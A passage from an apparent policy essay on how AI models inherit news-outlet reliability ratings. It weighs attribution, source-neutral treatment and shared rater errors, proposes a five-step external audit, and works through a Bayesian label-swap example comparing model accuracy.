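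Attribution can also make a well-established fact look like a matter of opinion. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta calls Grokipedia a "teach the controversy" encyclopedia and criticises its treatment of vaccines and autism for giving prominence to discredited researchers with retracted papers. A model that answered a question about vaccines by listing which fact-checkers held which view would make a similar mistake. Models should give the scientific evidence for factual claims and save attribution for contestable verdicts, such as whether an outlet is trustworthy or a group belongs on a list.

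A model that learned "the *Beacon* is unreliable" from text that cites no source may be unable to identify who made the judgment. If its developer only instructs it to attribute verdicts, it may name a rater that has never assessed the *Beacon*. It needs to find the rater's report before naming the rater, and to indicate when it can't find one.

Attribution is also harder when an agent skips a site without saying so, because there is no statement to attribute. The agent could tell the user, "I left out two sites that NewsGuard scores below 60." That would work for a rating the operator applied in search, but an agent can't reliably report a preference from training that it can't detect.

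### Treating every source alike

A developer neutralises a model by changing it so that source labels no longer affect its judgments or choices. A new or foreign outlet would then be judged the same way as a famous one, and an impostor would gain nothing by copying a trusted name. The developer also wouldn't have to choose between NewsGuard and its critics. This policy is most attractive to people who think the raters share a bias, because the model could use better evidence from any outlet without waiting for a rater to approve the outlet.

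Removing inherited verdicts works only if an article's content gives the model enough evidence to judge it. A competent liar can write a sober article with named sources, and a model that can't contact those sources may find it as convincing as a true one. Experiments have so far shown that developers can reduce how much an outlet's name affects a model's judgment, but not that models then judge real news more accurately.

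Treating all sources equally is also a verdict on their reliability. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, ignoring an outlet's name means giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. This assumes, almost certainly wrongly, that a report is no more likely to be true if it comes from Reuters than if it comes from InfoWars.

Supporters can reply that equal treatment is a procedure and not a belief. Some academic journals hide authors' names from reviewers because their editors think reviewers will judge a paper better without the name, not because they think all authors are equally good. This defence is good when the model can read a whole document and check its claims, but much weaker for an agent that sees two lines of a search result.

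The developer also has to decide which sources to treat alike. It might trust two newspapers equally but still trust a court record more than an anonymous post, which is a judgment about kinds of source. xAI made such a judgment when it singled out viewpoints from the media.

### When models share a rater's errors

A user who doubts one chatbot's answer can ask another, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. If both inherited the same error from one rater, the second will repeat it and seem to confirm the first answer.

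Khan and colleagues found that models with strong source preferences ranked sources in similar ways, possibly because they had learned from much the same web text. Agreement between chatbots may therefore be weak evidence that an outlet deserves its reputation.

The best argument for a project like Grokipedia is that an encyclopedia with different sources could reveal mistakes that Wikipedia's editors share with the models trained on their work. But Grokipedia is a poor example, because Grok adapted more than half of its initial articles from Wikipedia and now sometimes cites itself. If other developers train on Grokipedia, an error from a conversation with Grok could reach their models as an encyclopedia entry. A useful second opinion needs separate evidence, such as a fresh sample of an outlet's articles that people have checked against the original documents.

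### An audit that outsiders could repeat

A developer can audit a model and publish the results under any of these policies. Auditing doesn't require agreement about which outlets deserve trust, and a developer who skips it can't know whether a correction worked. Khan and colleagues call for auditing tools and greater transparency for this reason.

The main objection is that an audit measures a preference but can't show whether the preference is justified. If a developer reports that its model favours left-leaning outlets, politicians may demand equal treatment even if those outlets have better records on the stories tested. The developer should therefore measure accuracy in the same test. A workable audit could proceed as follows:

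1. List the ratings the developer used, with their dates and purposes. The list should include blocklists in public datasets, instructions to graders and scores that affect search results. The next three steps test the model itself, including for verdicts it absorbed from its training text.
2. Run label-swap tests on tasks like those the product performs. Asking a model which outlet it prefers isn't enough, because stated preferences often differ from actual choices. Each item should appear under both outlets' names, under an invented name and with no name, in different orders, and the auditor should already know which reports are true.
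3. Examine outlets on which raters disagree. If two raters disagree about 60 outlets and the model sides with one of them on 45, that is very unlikely to be chance, which would give about 30. To tell copying from similar criteria, the auditor should then check whether the model also repeats that rater's factual mistakes.
4. Check verdicts that raters revised after the model's training ended. The auditor asks about each outlet with and without the new report, and does the same for outlets whose ratings didn't change. A model that keeps to the old verdict with the new report in its prompt needs correction.
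5. Publish the results for every major release, including the failures. The auditor should release enough examples for others to repeat the work but keep some back, so that the developer can't train the model to pass.

Repeating the audit matters because products change, which is why Mehdizadeh and colleagues recommend repeated audits of Grokipedia. An outside auditor would be more credible than the developer, provided it doesn't sell the ratings being tested.

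### What a neutralised model gains and loses

A hypothetical label-swap test shows why the auditor needs to measure accuracy as well as equal treatment. The auditor collects 100 reports from the *Beacon* and 100 from a more careful outlet, the *Herald*. Twenty of the *Beacon*'s reports are true, compared with 90 of the *Herald*'s. At both outlets, 60% of true reports and 20% of false ones quote an official document. A quoted document therefore multiplies the odds that a report is true by 3 (0.6 ÷ 0.2), and the lack of one multiplies them by 0.5 (0.4 ÷ 0.8).

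The original model uses both outlets' records. A *Herald* report starts with odds of 9, which fall only to 4.5 without a document, so the model accepts all 100 and is right about 90. A *Beacon* report starts with odds of 0.25, which rise only to 0.75 with a document, so the model rejects all 100 and is right about 80. In total, the model gets 170 of the 200 reports right, or 85%. If the auditor puts the *Herald*'s name on a *Beacon* report, the model's answer changes from "reject" to "accept".

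The developer then neutralises the model, which now accepts any report with a document and rejects the rest. Swapping the outlets' names no longer changes its decisions. The model accepts 60% of true reports from each outlet, where it previously accepted all of the *Herald*'s and none of the *Beacon*'s. But it correctly classifies only 62 of the *Herald*'s reports and 76 of the *Beacon*'s, 138 in total, or 69%. It now accepts 12 true reports from the *Beacon*, but also 16 false ones, and it rejects 36 true reports from the *Herald*.

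Now suppose the *Beacon* has hired better editors and 90 of its 100 reports are true. The table compares the two models with a third that uses the *Beacon*'s current record.

| Model | Accuracy if the *Beacon* is still poor | Accuracy if the *Beacon* has improved |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the old record | 85% | 50% |
| Ignores outlets' names | 69% | 62% |
| Uses the current record | 85% | 90% |

Neutralising the model protects against an outdated verdict, but updating the verdict works better whenever someone can establish the outlet's current record. A neutralised model would lose less accuracy if it could open the documents and confirm that they were genuine, because the outlets' names would then add less information. A developer that reported only how equally each model treats the outlets would rank the neutralised model above the original in both cases, even though the neutralised model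 makes 32 more mistakes when the *Beacon* is still poor.
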